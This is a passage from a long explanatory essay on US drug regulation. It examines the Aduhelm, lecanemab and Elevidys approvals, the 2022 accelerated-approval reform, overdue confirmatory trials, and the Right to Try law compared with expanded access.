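In Alzheimer's disease, amyloid builds up as plaques in the brain years before symptoms appear. Aduhelm (aducanumab), an infused antibody, clears the plaques. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 people with early-stage disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors then scored their memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale.

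In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Seven months later, with more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a decline about 22% slower. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

Biogen argued that the two trials differed because more EMERGE patients had received a full course at the highest dose, as it had raised the dose for some patients partway through. ENGAGE patients who had received enough of the drug also seemed to do better. The explanation may be right, but Biogen picked out those patients after seeing the results, as Covis did with its 87 women. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, given the ENGAGE results. Ten said no, one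 was uncertain and none said yes.

The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. It granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, which both trials had clearly shown. The advisers had not voted on whether amyloid was a good enough surrogate, and three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on Liu's and Tibau's cancer drug studies. ENGAGE was evidence against the surrogate, because plaques had shrunk by 59% on the high dose and patients were no better off. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial.

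### Medicare's refusal

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, and Medicare decides separately whether the drug is reasonable and necessary for its members. Most people with Alzheimer's disease are over 65, so Medicare's decision mattered more to Biogen's sales. In April 2022 Medicare announced that it would pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in randomised trials. It would pay more widely for an antibody that won regular approval.

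Biogen first priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. It sold only about $3 million worth in 2021. Biogen (2024) announced in January 2024 that it was moving its resources to a newer antibody, Leqembi (lecanemab). Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen discontinues development and sales of aducanumab for AD* (2024) reports that the company said safety and effectiveness played no part in the decision. Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm* reports that Biogen also halted the confirmatory trial and returned the rights to Neurimmune, the Swiss firm that had licensed the drug to it. Patients with a prescription had to stop by November, according to the BrightFocus Foundation's *Alzheimer’s Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued*.

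Nobody will learn from that trial whether Aduhelm works. The uncertainty harmed few people, however, because few ever took the drug. Medicare's refusal came before doctors had made Aduhelm standard care and before Biogen had large revenues to defend. By the time Makena's trial failed, doctors had been recommending the treatment for 16 years. A payer can keep patients and companies from becoming dependent on an unproven drug much more easily than a regulator can end that dependence later. If the drug works, though, patients who cannot pay for it themselves must wait.

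### Lecanemab and the same surrogate

Lecanemab made that cost more plausible. Eisai, which developed it with Biogen, tested it in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on the scale used in Aduhelm's trials, compared with 1.66 on the placebo. This 0.45-point difference, or about 27%, was very unlikely to be due to chance. Neurologists disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of that size. Brain swelling, usually without symptoms, appeared on the scans of about 13% of patients on the drug and 2% on the placebo.

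The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, when these results were already public, and regular approval six months later. During those six months, Medicare kept to its rule and declined to pay for the drug, despite the successful large trial. It widened its coverage after the regular approval, according to AJMC, a managed care journal.

Lecanemab's results suggest that the FDA had a better case for relying on amyloid in 2021 than its critics allowed. Lecanemab's benefit was close to Aduhelm's 0.39 points in EMERGE, which makes it more likely that Aduhelm did something for patients who received enough of it. But another antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, cleared less plaque than Roche had expected and did not significantly slow decline in two large trials. As with HIV drugs and viral load, the size of the change in the surrogate seems to matter, so one drug's success does not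 remove the need for a trial of another. Lecanemab's price is also disputed. AJMC reports that it cost $26,500 a year, while estimates of a cost-effective price ranged from $8,900 to $21,500.

### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022, after the Makena hearing and the dispute over Aduhelm. The act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The agency must also set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets, by the date of approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. A company that does not pursue its trial with due diligence now breaks the law.

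FDORA also replaced the hearing with a process in which the company gets notice and an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public may comment. The FDA must consult outside advisers only if the company asks and no panel has already advised on the question. These changes did not apply to Makena because Congress exempted withdrawals already in progress.

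These changes would have helped only in part. Makena's confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, so requiring that would have changed nothing, though enrolment targets might have exposed the recruitment problem sooner. The new procedure could have shortened the two years between AMAG's request and the hearing, and it would not have needed a second panel because one had already voted in 2019. It would not have shortened the year that the FDA took to propose withdrawal. For Aduhelm, requiring a trial to be under way could have made a real difference, because Biogen started its confirmatory trial only about a year after approval.

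Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that the changes make it less likely that a company could delay as Makena's owners did. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer at Harvard, was more doubtful. He pointed out that the FDA had approved Makena on weak evidence because it wanted to help patients with a serious problem, and that nothing in the reform prevents it from doing so again. He also thought the new procedures were still long. The law firm commentary on JD Supra likewise predicts that companies will have ample opportunity to propose alternatives before they lose an approval.

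The FDA still depends on companies to give up most failed drugs voluntarily. Rachel Sachs, a law professor at Washington University, told BioPharma Dive that the agency had persuaded several cancer drug makers to do so. If more companies fought as Covis did, the agency would have far less time for each case.

### Overdue studies in 2026

*The scale of prolonged uncertainty* (2026), a conference abstract, found that overdue confirmatory trials were still common among drugs with accelerated approval in January 2026, four years after the reform. The largest group of affected patients, about 34,000 to 36,500 people, had a type of lung cancer that adagrasib treats. The smallest group outside infectious diseases was about 334 people with a rare soft-tissue cancer.

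*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News article, covers all the studies that the FDA orders after a drug or medical device goes on sale, not only those for accelerated approval. Hilzenrath found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. He describes Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some FDA experts had opposed its approval in 2021, partly because its maker had supplied little safety data. The agency approved it and ordered a safety study of 300 patients to measure dangers that included liver damage. By late 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

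A study of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, reported by RAPS, was more reassuring. It found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023. They published 94% of the completed trials that tested whether a drug worked, but only 75% of those that tested safety. The study covered far fewer trials than KFF's count and no devices, and the completed trials may have finished late.

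Tavneos had regular approval, so neither the reform's penalties for slow trials nor its faster withdrawal procedure applies to it. In April 2026 the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval under the older law, which gives the company the right to request a hearing.

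## Elevidys, a gene therapy that cannot be undone

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, with a single infusion that carries a gene into a boy's muscle cells. He cannot stop the treatment afterward, as women could stop their weekly Makena injections when that drug's confirmatory trial failed. The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023, widened the approval in 2024 although its own confirmatory trial had missed its main goal, and narrowed it in 2025 after two patients died.

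### The disease and the shortened protein

Duchenne is an inherited disease that affects about one boy in 3,300. These boys lack working dystrophin, a protein that links a muscle cell's inner skeleton to its outer membrane, and their muscles break down. Boys taking steroids usually gain strength until about age six and then decline. Most can no longer walk by 12 or 13, and the weakness later reaches the heart and breathing muscles. With the best care, half live to about 41.

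The dystrophin gene is too large to fit inside the harmless viruses that gene therapies use as carriers, so Sarepta Therapeutics, the maker of Elevidys, used a gene for micro-dystrophin, a protein about a third of the normal size. Sarepta was imitating Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which people make a shortened dystrophin. In 1990 researchers described a patient who was missing 46% of the protein and was only slightly affected. But an FDA staff review, *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024), points out that this patient's protein kept parts that micro-dystrophin lacks.

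Sarepta proposed the amount of micro-dystrophin in a muscle sample taken 12 weeks after the infusion as its surrogate endpoint. A lack of dystrophin causes the disease, so a working substitute should slow it. But the infusion is designed to make muscles produce micro-dystrophin, so finding the protein shows that the gene arrived and is active, not whether the shortened protein can function in place of full-length dystrophin.

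FDA staff told Sarepta in 2018 that they did not accept the surrogate, and in 2021 that they were still unconvinced. Sarepta replied in 2022 that the FDA had set a precedent by giving accelerated approval, since 2016, to four Duchenne drugs that help muscles make shortened dystrophin. The staff answered that shortened dystrophins differ too much for evidence about one to support the others. The precedent was also weak because none of the four drugs had a confirmed benefit by 2024. One had already failed a randomised trial, and in late 2025 Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reported that Sarepta's confirmatory trial of such drugs had missed its goal.

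### Approval for four- and five-year-olds

The main evidence in 2023 was a trial of 41 boys aged four to seven, whom researchers randomly assigned to Elevidys or a placebo. They scored each boy on the North Star scale, which rates how well he does tasks such as standing up, climbing and running. *Expression of SRP-9001 dystrophin and stabilization of motor function* reports that after 48 weeks the treated boys had gained 1.7 points and the placebo group 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were not equally strong at the start, which probably made the comparison less clear.

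In May 2023, family members and doctors showed videos of treated boys to the FDA's outside advisers, who voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval. The agency's own reviewers advised against approval, but Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them on 22 June.

In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed with his staff that the trial as a whole showed no benefit and that studies without a randomised comparison group were no help. He relied on the four- and five-year-olds. Those on Elevidys gained 4.3 points and those on placebo 1.9, and the treated boys with more micro-dystrophin tended to do better. This comparison included only eight treated boys, and Sarepta had not specified it in advance as a test of the drug. Makena's owner had also picked out a promising group after its trial failed, but Marks had a better reason for his choice. The researchers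 had balanced the treatment and placebo groups by age from the start, and younger boys have less irreparable muscle damage.

The FDA limited the approval to boys aged four and five who could walk. In its approval letter, the agency gave a better North Star score as an example of the benefit that the confirmatory trial had to show, and warned that it might withdraw the approval if the trial did not show that benefit. The trial, EMBARK, had already enrolled all its patients, and its results were due within months.

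### EMBARK and the wider approval

EMBARK compared 63 boys on Elevidys with 62 on placebo, all aged four to seven. The researchers had made it large enough to detect a difference of 2.2 points on the North Star scale. After a year the difference was 0.65 points.

| Result after one year | Advantage of Elevidys | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| North Star score, all boys (main goal) | 0.65 points | −0.45 to 1.74 |
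| North Star score, ages four and five | 1.32 points | −0.23 to 2.87 |
| North Star score, ages six and seven | 0.06 points | −1.52 to 1.64 |
| Time to rise from the floor | 0.64 seconds | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Time to walk or run 10 metres | 0.42 seconds | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| Time to climb four steps | 0.36 seconds | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Time to walk or run 100 metres | 3.29 seconds | −1.70 to 8.28 |

Sarepta asked the FDA to approve Elevidys for Duchenne patients generally, citing the faster times. Singer and Wang recommended refusal. Sarepta had not planned a correction for testing so many outcomes, so nobody could tell whether the faster times came from the drug or from chance. The reviewers also thought it was unclear whether such small gains would matter to a boy, even if they were real. They accepted that some patients seemed to have benefited, and that a lasting improvement was unlikely to be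 a placebo effect. But two randomised trials had failed to show a benefit, so any benefit might be confined to a group that nobody could yet identify.

Marks overruled his staff again. In a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he accepted that the trial had missed its main goal but called the faster times and other supporting results "compelling". He pointed out that the FDA had recently approved two other Duchenne drugs because they improved the time to rise or the time to climb four steps. He also cited research on how large a change in these tests must be to matter to patients. Elevidys fell a little short of that threshold for the 10-metre run, but he wrote that it was "well above" it for rising from the floor. That claim seems to rest on a misprint. The memo gives the gain as 0.4 rises per second with a likely range of 0.02 to 0.07, so the true figure is presumably 0.04, which is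 still above the threshold of 0.023 but by a much smaller margin.

The two sides also disagreed about the surrogate. EMBARK's researchers had muscle samples from only 17 treated boys. Marks found that those with more micro-dystrophin tended to run 10 metres and climb steps faster. In the FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who ran the office that evaluated the trials, found that more micro-dystrophin seemed, if anything, to go with worse North Star scores. She concluded that so few samples could neither confirm nor rule out the surrogate. Public Citizen added that micro-dystrophin levels had recently failed to show clinical relevance in a trial of another Duchenne gene therapy.

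On 20 June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys regular approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. According to BioPharma Dive, three review teams and two senior officials had recommended against approval.

The extension to patients who could no longer walk had the least evidence. Sarepta had treated eight of them. In six, arm function had fallen by 3.8 points, compared with 6.3 points in 54 untreated patients from another study. Marks counted this comparison in the drug's favour, although a year earlier he had rejected comparisons with outside patients as unhelpful because the course of the disease and the quality of care vary so much.

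### Two deaths and a narrower label

When the FDA widened the approval, Sarepta had safety data on 156 treated patients. None had died, but about 40% had shown signs of liver injury. Only eight of the patients could not walk, far too few to reveal a rare danger. If the infusion killed one such patient in 50, the chance of seeing no deaths among eight would be 85%. Older patients also receive more of the virus because the dose rises with body weight, so a boy weighing 60 kilograms gets three times as much as one weighing 20.

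By June 2025, two boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment. Both were hospitalized less than two months after the infusion. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys in the United States to patients who could not walk. In July, after a patient died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, then paused them, and about a week later resumed supply for patients who could walk.

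The FDA (2025) approved a new label on 14 November. It includes a boxed warning about liver failure and instructions for patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion, and it limits Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. Sarepta cooperated, and the change took five months from the June halt, compared with 49 months for Makena's withdrawal. The change prevented further deaths in the riskiest group but could not help patients who had already had the infusion.

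The agency also ordered a study that will follow 200 treated patients for at least a year to measure how often the liver is injured. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the drug works. Elevidys now has regular approval for patients who can walk, so Sarepta no longer has to run a confirmatory trial for them.

Sarepta hopes to offer Elevidys again to patients who cannot walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), an American parents' organisation, describes a new study of about 25 of these patients. They take sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, for 14 days before the infusion and 12 weeks after it to try to protect the liver. The company was enrolling patients by March 2026 and expected to finish collecting the main data in the second half of the year. It will then discuss with the FDA whether to resume sales to this group.

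In January 2026 the company announced that the boys treated first in EMBARK were doing significantly better after three years, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026). The trial no longer had an untreated group by then, because the boys on placebo had received Elevidys in the second year. Any three-year comparison with untreated boys has to use patients from outside the trial, the kind of evidence that both Marks and his staff had discounted in 2023.

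Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported $98.1 million in second-quarter revenue from it, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) describes falling sales and emerging competition.

### What families and reviewers each stood to lose

Muscle that a boy loses to Duchenne does not grow back, and this was the strongest argument for access. If the FDA takes three years to find out whether Elevidys works, a five-year-old near the peak of his strength will be eight by then, and the drug may have much less muscle left to protect. For a boy of 12 who is about to stop walking, three years is far too long. Most families also had no better option. Steroids only delay the decline, and the four earlier dystrophin drugs each suit a minority of patients. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2023) welcomed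 the first approval and promised to keep working for access.

The families' own observations are harder to weigh. A parent who watches a son climb stairs for the first time has seen a real improvement, but boys of this age often improve without treatment, and those on placebo in EMBARK gained 1.92 points in a year. A video of a treated boy can't show how he would have done without the infusion.

The reviewers also worried that a boy who gets nothing from Elevidys may permanently lose his chance of a better gene therapy. The immune system responds to the virus that carries the gene by making antibodies, which can disable the virus if a doctor gives it again. A boy who got too low a dose therefore cannot have another. The antibodies also attack related viruses, so other gene therapies of this type may not work in him either. Singer and Wang concluded that patients "likely have only one opportunity"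 to receive this type of therapy. EMBARK excluded boys who already had high levels of antibodies against the virus.

Fashoyin-Aje was also concerned about evidence, and wanted to explore another randomised trial in the boys whom Sarepta thought most likely to benefit. She warned that a broad approval would make such a trial "highly infeasible". As with Makena, few people would accept a placebo.

In 2023, Marks had accepted both arguments about irreversible loss. He approved Elevidys for younger boys partly because they might miss the age at which it could help, and kept it from older boys partly because an ineffective infusion could prevent them from receiving a later therapy. In 2024 he gave the second argument much less weight. He wrote that rival gene therapies might prove better, but that none had been approved and patients were declining in the meantime.

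### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether a government should develop a piece of wild land or preserve it, when it cannot restore the land after developing it. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value, because the government can still choose to develop it after learning more. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for someone who does not mind risk. A comparison of average costs and benefits that ignores the chance to learn will therefore favour development too often.

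The same reasoning applies to a five-year-old boy who is offered a gene therapy with an even chance of working. If it works, it gives him four extra years of good muscle function, or only three if he waits a year, because he will have lost muscle in the meantime. Trial results will come out during that year. A different gene therapy will also become available, which would give a boy without antibodies an extra year and a half of good muscle function but would not help a boy who has already had an infusion.

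| Choice | Extra years if the first therapy works | Extra years if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the first therapy now | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Skip it and have the later therapy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait a year for the trial, then choose | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Waiting is better than the infusion because the boy can use the trial result, though someone who compares only the first two rows will choose the infusion. If he waits, he loses a year if the therapy works, but can still receive the later therapy if it does not.

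The result depends on the infusion being irreversible. If the first therapy were a pill that left no antibodies, he could start it at once and switch if the trial failed. His average would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 years, and waiting would be a mistake. The case for early approval is therefore stronger for a drug like Tarvex than for a gene therapy with the same chance of working.

Let D be what the boy loses by having a working therapy a year late, and L the value of the later therapy that a useless infusion would cost him. Having the infusion now is better than waiting only when

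p × D > (1 − p) × L

This has the same form as the approve-now rule, but the gain on the left is only the part lost by waiting, here one year of the four. The therapy therefore needs a 60% chance of working (1.5 ÷ 2.5). Without the option to wait, it would need only about 38% (1.5 ÷ 4).

### When waiting is also irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when the person who waits can still do later what he could have done today. Duchenne doesn't meet this condition, because boys lose muscle while they wait. Suppose the boy is older and losing muscle fast, so that a year's delay would cut the infusion's benefit, if it works, from four years to one, and the later therapy would give him only half a year. At even odds that the infusion works, having it now still averages two years, while waiting averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Having it now is the better choice if its chance of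 working is above 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14%.

The example puts the families' argument in numbers, and that argument is sound but incomplete. It does not settle the matter for older boys, because the muscle damage that makes delay so harmful to them also makes the therapy less likely to work. The example also leaves out the risk that the infusion kills the boy, and both patients who died could no longer walk.

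The case for waiting was much stronger when Marks first approved Elevidys, in June 2023. EMBARK was due to report by the autumn, so a refusal would have delayed treatment by a few months for most four- and five-year-olds. If a boy loses half a year of function by waiting and the later therapy would still give him a year and a half, the first therapy needs a 75% chance of working to justify not waiting. An 8-to-6 vote and a result in eight boys do not support a probability nearly that high. The strongest objection is that some boys were nearly six and even a short delay might have harmed them, but an exception for those boys would have been enough.

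Waiting for a trial's result is useful only if the result could change the decision. EMBARK missed its main goal, and the FDA then widened the approval. If Marks would have approved Elevidys whatever the trial found, he lost nothing by approving it early. Someone who thinks he misread EMBARK will see this as a criticism of the 2024 decision rather than a defence of the earlier one.

In June 2024 no other trial was about to show whether Elevidys works in boys who can walk. A new one would have needed time to recruit and a year of follow-up, and Sarepta might not have paid for it. If Elevidys works, refusing approval would have meant that boys who were then four or five lost some muscle they could never regain. If it does not work, the approval led many boys to use their one chance of a gene therapy on it. The approval also made it unlikely that anyone would run a trial that could have shown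 the families of boys diagnosed later that the drug does not work.

A further trial could have reduced both losses. In EMBARK, the boys on placebo received Elevidys after a year, so everyone who joined got the drug and researchers still had a year of comparison with placebo. Fashoyin-Aje's proposed trial could have used the same design, but it could have treated only as many boys as it had places for.

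## Right to Try and expanded access

In the United States, a patient who cannot get into a trial may still be able to get a drug that the FDA has not approved, by one of two routes. Under expanded access, a doctor asks the FDA to let the patient have the drug outside a trial. Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, the patient, doctor and manufacturer can go ahead without asking the agency. Supporters of the act believed that the FDA was keeping dying patients from drugs that might save them. If they were right, many more patients should have received such drugs after it passed.

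### The argument from consent

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market policy group in Arizona, wrote the model Right to Try bill and led the campaign for it. The institute's *Everyone Deserves the Right to Try* (2014) begins with Kianna Karnes, a mother of four who had kidney cancer. The only approved drug failed her. Pfizer and Bayer were testing new ones, but she could not join a trial because her cancer had once spread to her brain. Her father spent months seeking access, with help from a congressman and coverage in the Wall Street Journal. The FDA gave permission on 24 March 2005, the day she died. Within a year, the agency had approved both drugs. Goldwater blames the FDA's process, but its account doesn't show how much of the delay came from the companies.

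Goldwater argues that a dying adult should be allowed to take a risk that falls on that person alone. Officials may decide what is safe enough for the general public, but whether a treatment that is unlikely to work is reasonable for one patient is a personal judgment that a reviewer cannot make from a medical record. Goldwater adds that trial volunteers take the same unproven drugs, and that the FDA protects them by requiring informed consent rather than forbidding them to take part.

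Under the approve-now rule, a patient facing Tarvex's figures, six months to gain and two to lose, should want at least a 25% chance that the drug works. Another patient, who expects to spend those two months in a hospital bed and values them at only half a month, needs only about an 8% chance (0.5 ÷ 6.5). This argument is strongest on this point, because the FDA can't know how either patient values the time she has left. But the FDA can usually make a better estimate than they can of the chance that the drug works. The argument also covers only risks that fall on the person who consents, and much of the risk from AI development falls on other people.

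### The Abigail Alliance lawsuit

The father of a young woman with cancer founded the Abigail Alliance after she tried and failed to get an experimental drug. The group wanted the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to dying patients after Phase 1. FDA officials replied in 2003 that this would give "almost total weight to the goal of early availability", and that most experimental cancer drugs could kill patients. The Alliance sued, arguing that the Constitution's protection of life and liberty includes a right to try to save one's own life.

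In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the Alliance by eight votes to two, reversing a 2006 decision by a divided panel of the court. The Alliance had relied on three old legal doctrines. A person under attack may use force in self-defence, even at great risk; a person facing disaster may sometimes break the law out of necessity; and anyone who deliberately stops a rescuer from giving necessary help is liable for the harm.

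The majority answered that self-defence covers reasonable force, not an unlimited right to accept danger, and that Congress had already settled the question of necessity by restricting unapproved drugs. It held that nobody could call an unproven drug necessary to save a life. Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, said this confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. By that reasoning, she wrote, a driver heading for a cliff would not need to brake, because nobody can know beforehand whether the car will stop. She was right about the word "necessary", but drivers know that brakes usually work and never make a car go faster, while an unproven drug may well hasten death.

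The majority left the question of whether dying patients should have these drugs to the elected branches, which it said were better placed to strike the balance and could change it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2008, and Goldwater took its case to state legislatures. About 40 states had passed Right to Try laws by the time Congress passed the federal one.

### Three replies

Consent means little if the patient does not know roughly what she is agreeing to, and a Phase 1 trial, which usually has only 20 to 80 volunteers, reveals little about a drug. By Goldwater's own figures, about a third of the drugs in Phase 2 go on to Phase 3, and the FDA approves about three-quarters of the applications it receives. Even if no drug failed in Phase 3, only about a quarter of those entering Phase 2 would reach the market.

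Goldwater is right that trial volunteers face unknown dangers too, but researchers screen and monitor them closely. People who want a drug outside a trial have often been turned away from one for being too sick, and the same dose may be more dangerous for them. The FDA also has unpublished results from other trials and patients. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on access to unapproved drugs at New York University, told FactCheck.org that the agency uses this information to make companies change a treatment plan before it allows a request. The FDA's access to this information is the best reply to Goldwater, because someone can accept a patient's right to choose and still want her to have the agency's advice.

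A second worry is exploitation. The D.C. Circuit cited a 1979 Supreme Court opinion on laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, that warned of entrepreneurs who sell useless cures to dying people. Relias Media's *Right to Try in Oncology* reports a warning from Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues that companies might offer the services of doctors who, for a fee, certify patients as eligible. The 2018 law lets a drug company charge only its direct costs, so the company makes no profit on the drug itself. But the law also frees the company from liability, and frees doctors from it except for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate harm, which leaves an exploited patient with little recourse.

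Trials also need participants. Michael Friedman, then a senior FDA official, said that the price of helping one patient "cannot be to sacrifice the system" that finds out which drugs work. Naomi Lopez Bauman (2018), who directed Goldwater's healthcare policy work, calls it absurd in *"Right to Try" Marks New Era* to put researchers' interest in data above a patient's own decision. She leaves out the people who most need the data, later patients with the same disease. But both routes are for patients who cannot join a trial, so using them as intended takes nobody out of one. Friedman's objection has more force against what the Abigail Alliance wanted, because sales after Phase 1 would give companies less reason to finish trials and patients less reason to join them.

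### How the two routes work

Suppose the drug Tarvex has finished Phase 1, and a woman with lung cancer cannot join the next trial because the cancer has spread to her brain. Bodie describes the rules that would apply to this patient.

| Step | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient qualifies | Has a serious or life-threatening disease, has no comparable treatment and cannot join a trial | Has a life-threatening disease, has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial |
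| Drug qualifies | Can be at any stage of human testing | Has finished Phase 1, has no approval for any use and is still in active development |
| Doctor decides | Judges that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease | Certifies that she has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial |
| Company agrees | Must be willing to supply the drug | Must be willing to supply the drug |
| Patient consents | FDA rules say what the doctor must explain | She must consent in writing, but the law does not define informed consent |
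| FDA reviews | Checks that the evidence supports the use and that it will not interfere with trials | No role |
| Ethics board reviews | Must agree | No role |
| FDA receives reports | Serious, unexpected side effects at once | One summary a year of doses, patients, uses and known serious side effects |

Expanded access used to be more cumbersome. Goldwater complained in 2014 that the application form listed an average completion time of 100 hours. The FDA drafted a simpler form in 2015 and estimated that a doctor could complete it in about 45 minutes. Since October 2017, one member of an ethics board has been able to agree on behalf of the whole board, which helps patients far from big hospitals. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by phone, and the written request can follow within 15 working days. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency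 took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests.

Right to Try covers patients with life-threatening conditions, even if they are not terminally ill. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, wanted Congress to limit it to terminal illness because many life-threatening conditions are manageable. Under the wording Congress chose, patients with diabetes or heart disease could qualify once they had exhausted approved treatments. The argument from consent is weaker for these patients because they might give up years of life for a drug that fails.

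### The limit on outcome data

Companies fear that if a very sick patient dies after taking their drug outside a trial, the FDA will count the death against the drug. The 2018 law therefore forbids the agency from using the results of Right to Try patients against a drug, including to delay its approval, unless the company asks the agency to use them or they are critical to judging the drug's safety. In the second case, the FDA must give the company written notice with a public health justification.

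The fear has some basis, as the newspaper reports of deaths among parallel-track patients on the HIV drug ddI showed. But FDA reviewers already allow for patients outside trials tending to be sicker. The agency said in 2017 that it knew of no case in which side effects under expanded access had stopped it approving a drug. Its officials also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, that data from expanded access had helped support several approvals.

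The limit also makes the evidence one-sided. A company can ask the FDA to consider Right to Try patients who did well, but the agency must ignore those who did badly unless their cases are critical to safety. If ten patients take Tarvex and their cancers grow as fast as ever, but the drug does them no harm, the FDA cannot count those results against it.

### Use of the two routes

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs supplied under the law from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. A drug supplied in more than one period may be counted each time, so there may be fewer than 21 different drugs. The FDA did not use outcome data for any of them, and no company asked it to. Companies must report how many patients they treated, but the FDA publishes only the number of drugs.

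Many more people use expanded access than Right to Try. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* lists 17,964 requests for single patients in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, and the agency allowed 17,806 (99%) of them. More than a third were emergency requests to the FDA's biologics centre in 2020, most likely because of Covid-19. Excluding those, the agency still allowed 98.7%.

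These figures cannot show how many doctors were put off by the paperwork, or how many patients never reached the FDA because a company had refused. Goldwater argued in 2014 that the burden of applying stopped most requests before the agency saw them. That was a reasonable suspicion when the form took many hours. The Right to Try law removed the form, which tested Goldwater's claim, and in more than six years companies supplied at most 21 drugs under the law.

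*Expanded Access and Right To Try Requests* (2021) reports a survey of 238 community oncologists, cancer doctors who mostly work outside large research hospitals. Between October 2019 and February 2020, 46% said they had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14% through Right to Try. Of those who tried each route, 89% succeeded with expanded access and 73% with Right to Try. About 24 doctors in this small sample therefore said they had obtained a drug under Right to Try, more than one would expect if patients had used it only a handful of times. Some may have confused the two routes, since the researchers concluded that doctors' understanding of both could be improved.

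### The claim of thousands of lives

President Donald Trump, who signed the Right to Try law, said in April and again in May 2026 that it had saved thousands of lives. When FactCheck.org checked this for *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, the White House supplied no evidence, and the FDA did not answer a request for the number of patients treated. The Goldwater Institute said that privacy laws prevented it from tracking use. Fernandez Lynch knew of only a handful of reported cases, and Bateman-House called Trump's claim a "gross misestimate".

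The missing patient count leaves some uncertainty, but not enough to make the claim plausible. Suppose the law had saved 2,000 lives, the minimum for "thousands," and the drugs had saved one in ten people who took them, a very good rate for drugs at this stage. Companies would have had to treat 20,000 people, or about 950 for each of the 21 drugs. That total exceeds the number of single-patient requests the FDA allowed under expanded access in five years, including the first year of the pandemic.

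The law may have helped people indirectly. Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon at the libertarian Cato Institute, says the campaign made more people aware of expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify it. The timing is consistent with this, since states began passing Right to Try laws in 2014 and a simpler request form followed in 2015. Single-patient requests rose from about 1,200 a year in fiscal years 2010 to 2015 to 2,288 in 2023. The simpler form may have caused much of that rise, but nobody has measured how much either the form or the publicity contributed.

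### Why removing the regulator changed little

Neither route obliges a company to supply its drug. The campaign itself publicized a case in which the manufacturer was the obstacle. In March 2014 millions of Americans heard about a seven-year-old boy with cancer who had an infection that no existing drug could treat. His doctors wanted to try an experimental antiviral, and the FDA had the power to allow it, but the manufacturer refused and supplied the drug only after a public outcry.

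Companies often have good reasons to refuse requests for unapproved drugs. Early in testing, a company may have made only enough of the drug for its trials, and it doesn't know how many requests will follow the first. Its staff are preparing those trials and the application for approval. One chief executive who refused a request said the company could not risk slowing an approval that would help hundreds or thousands of people.

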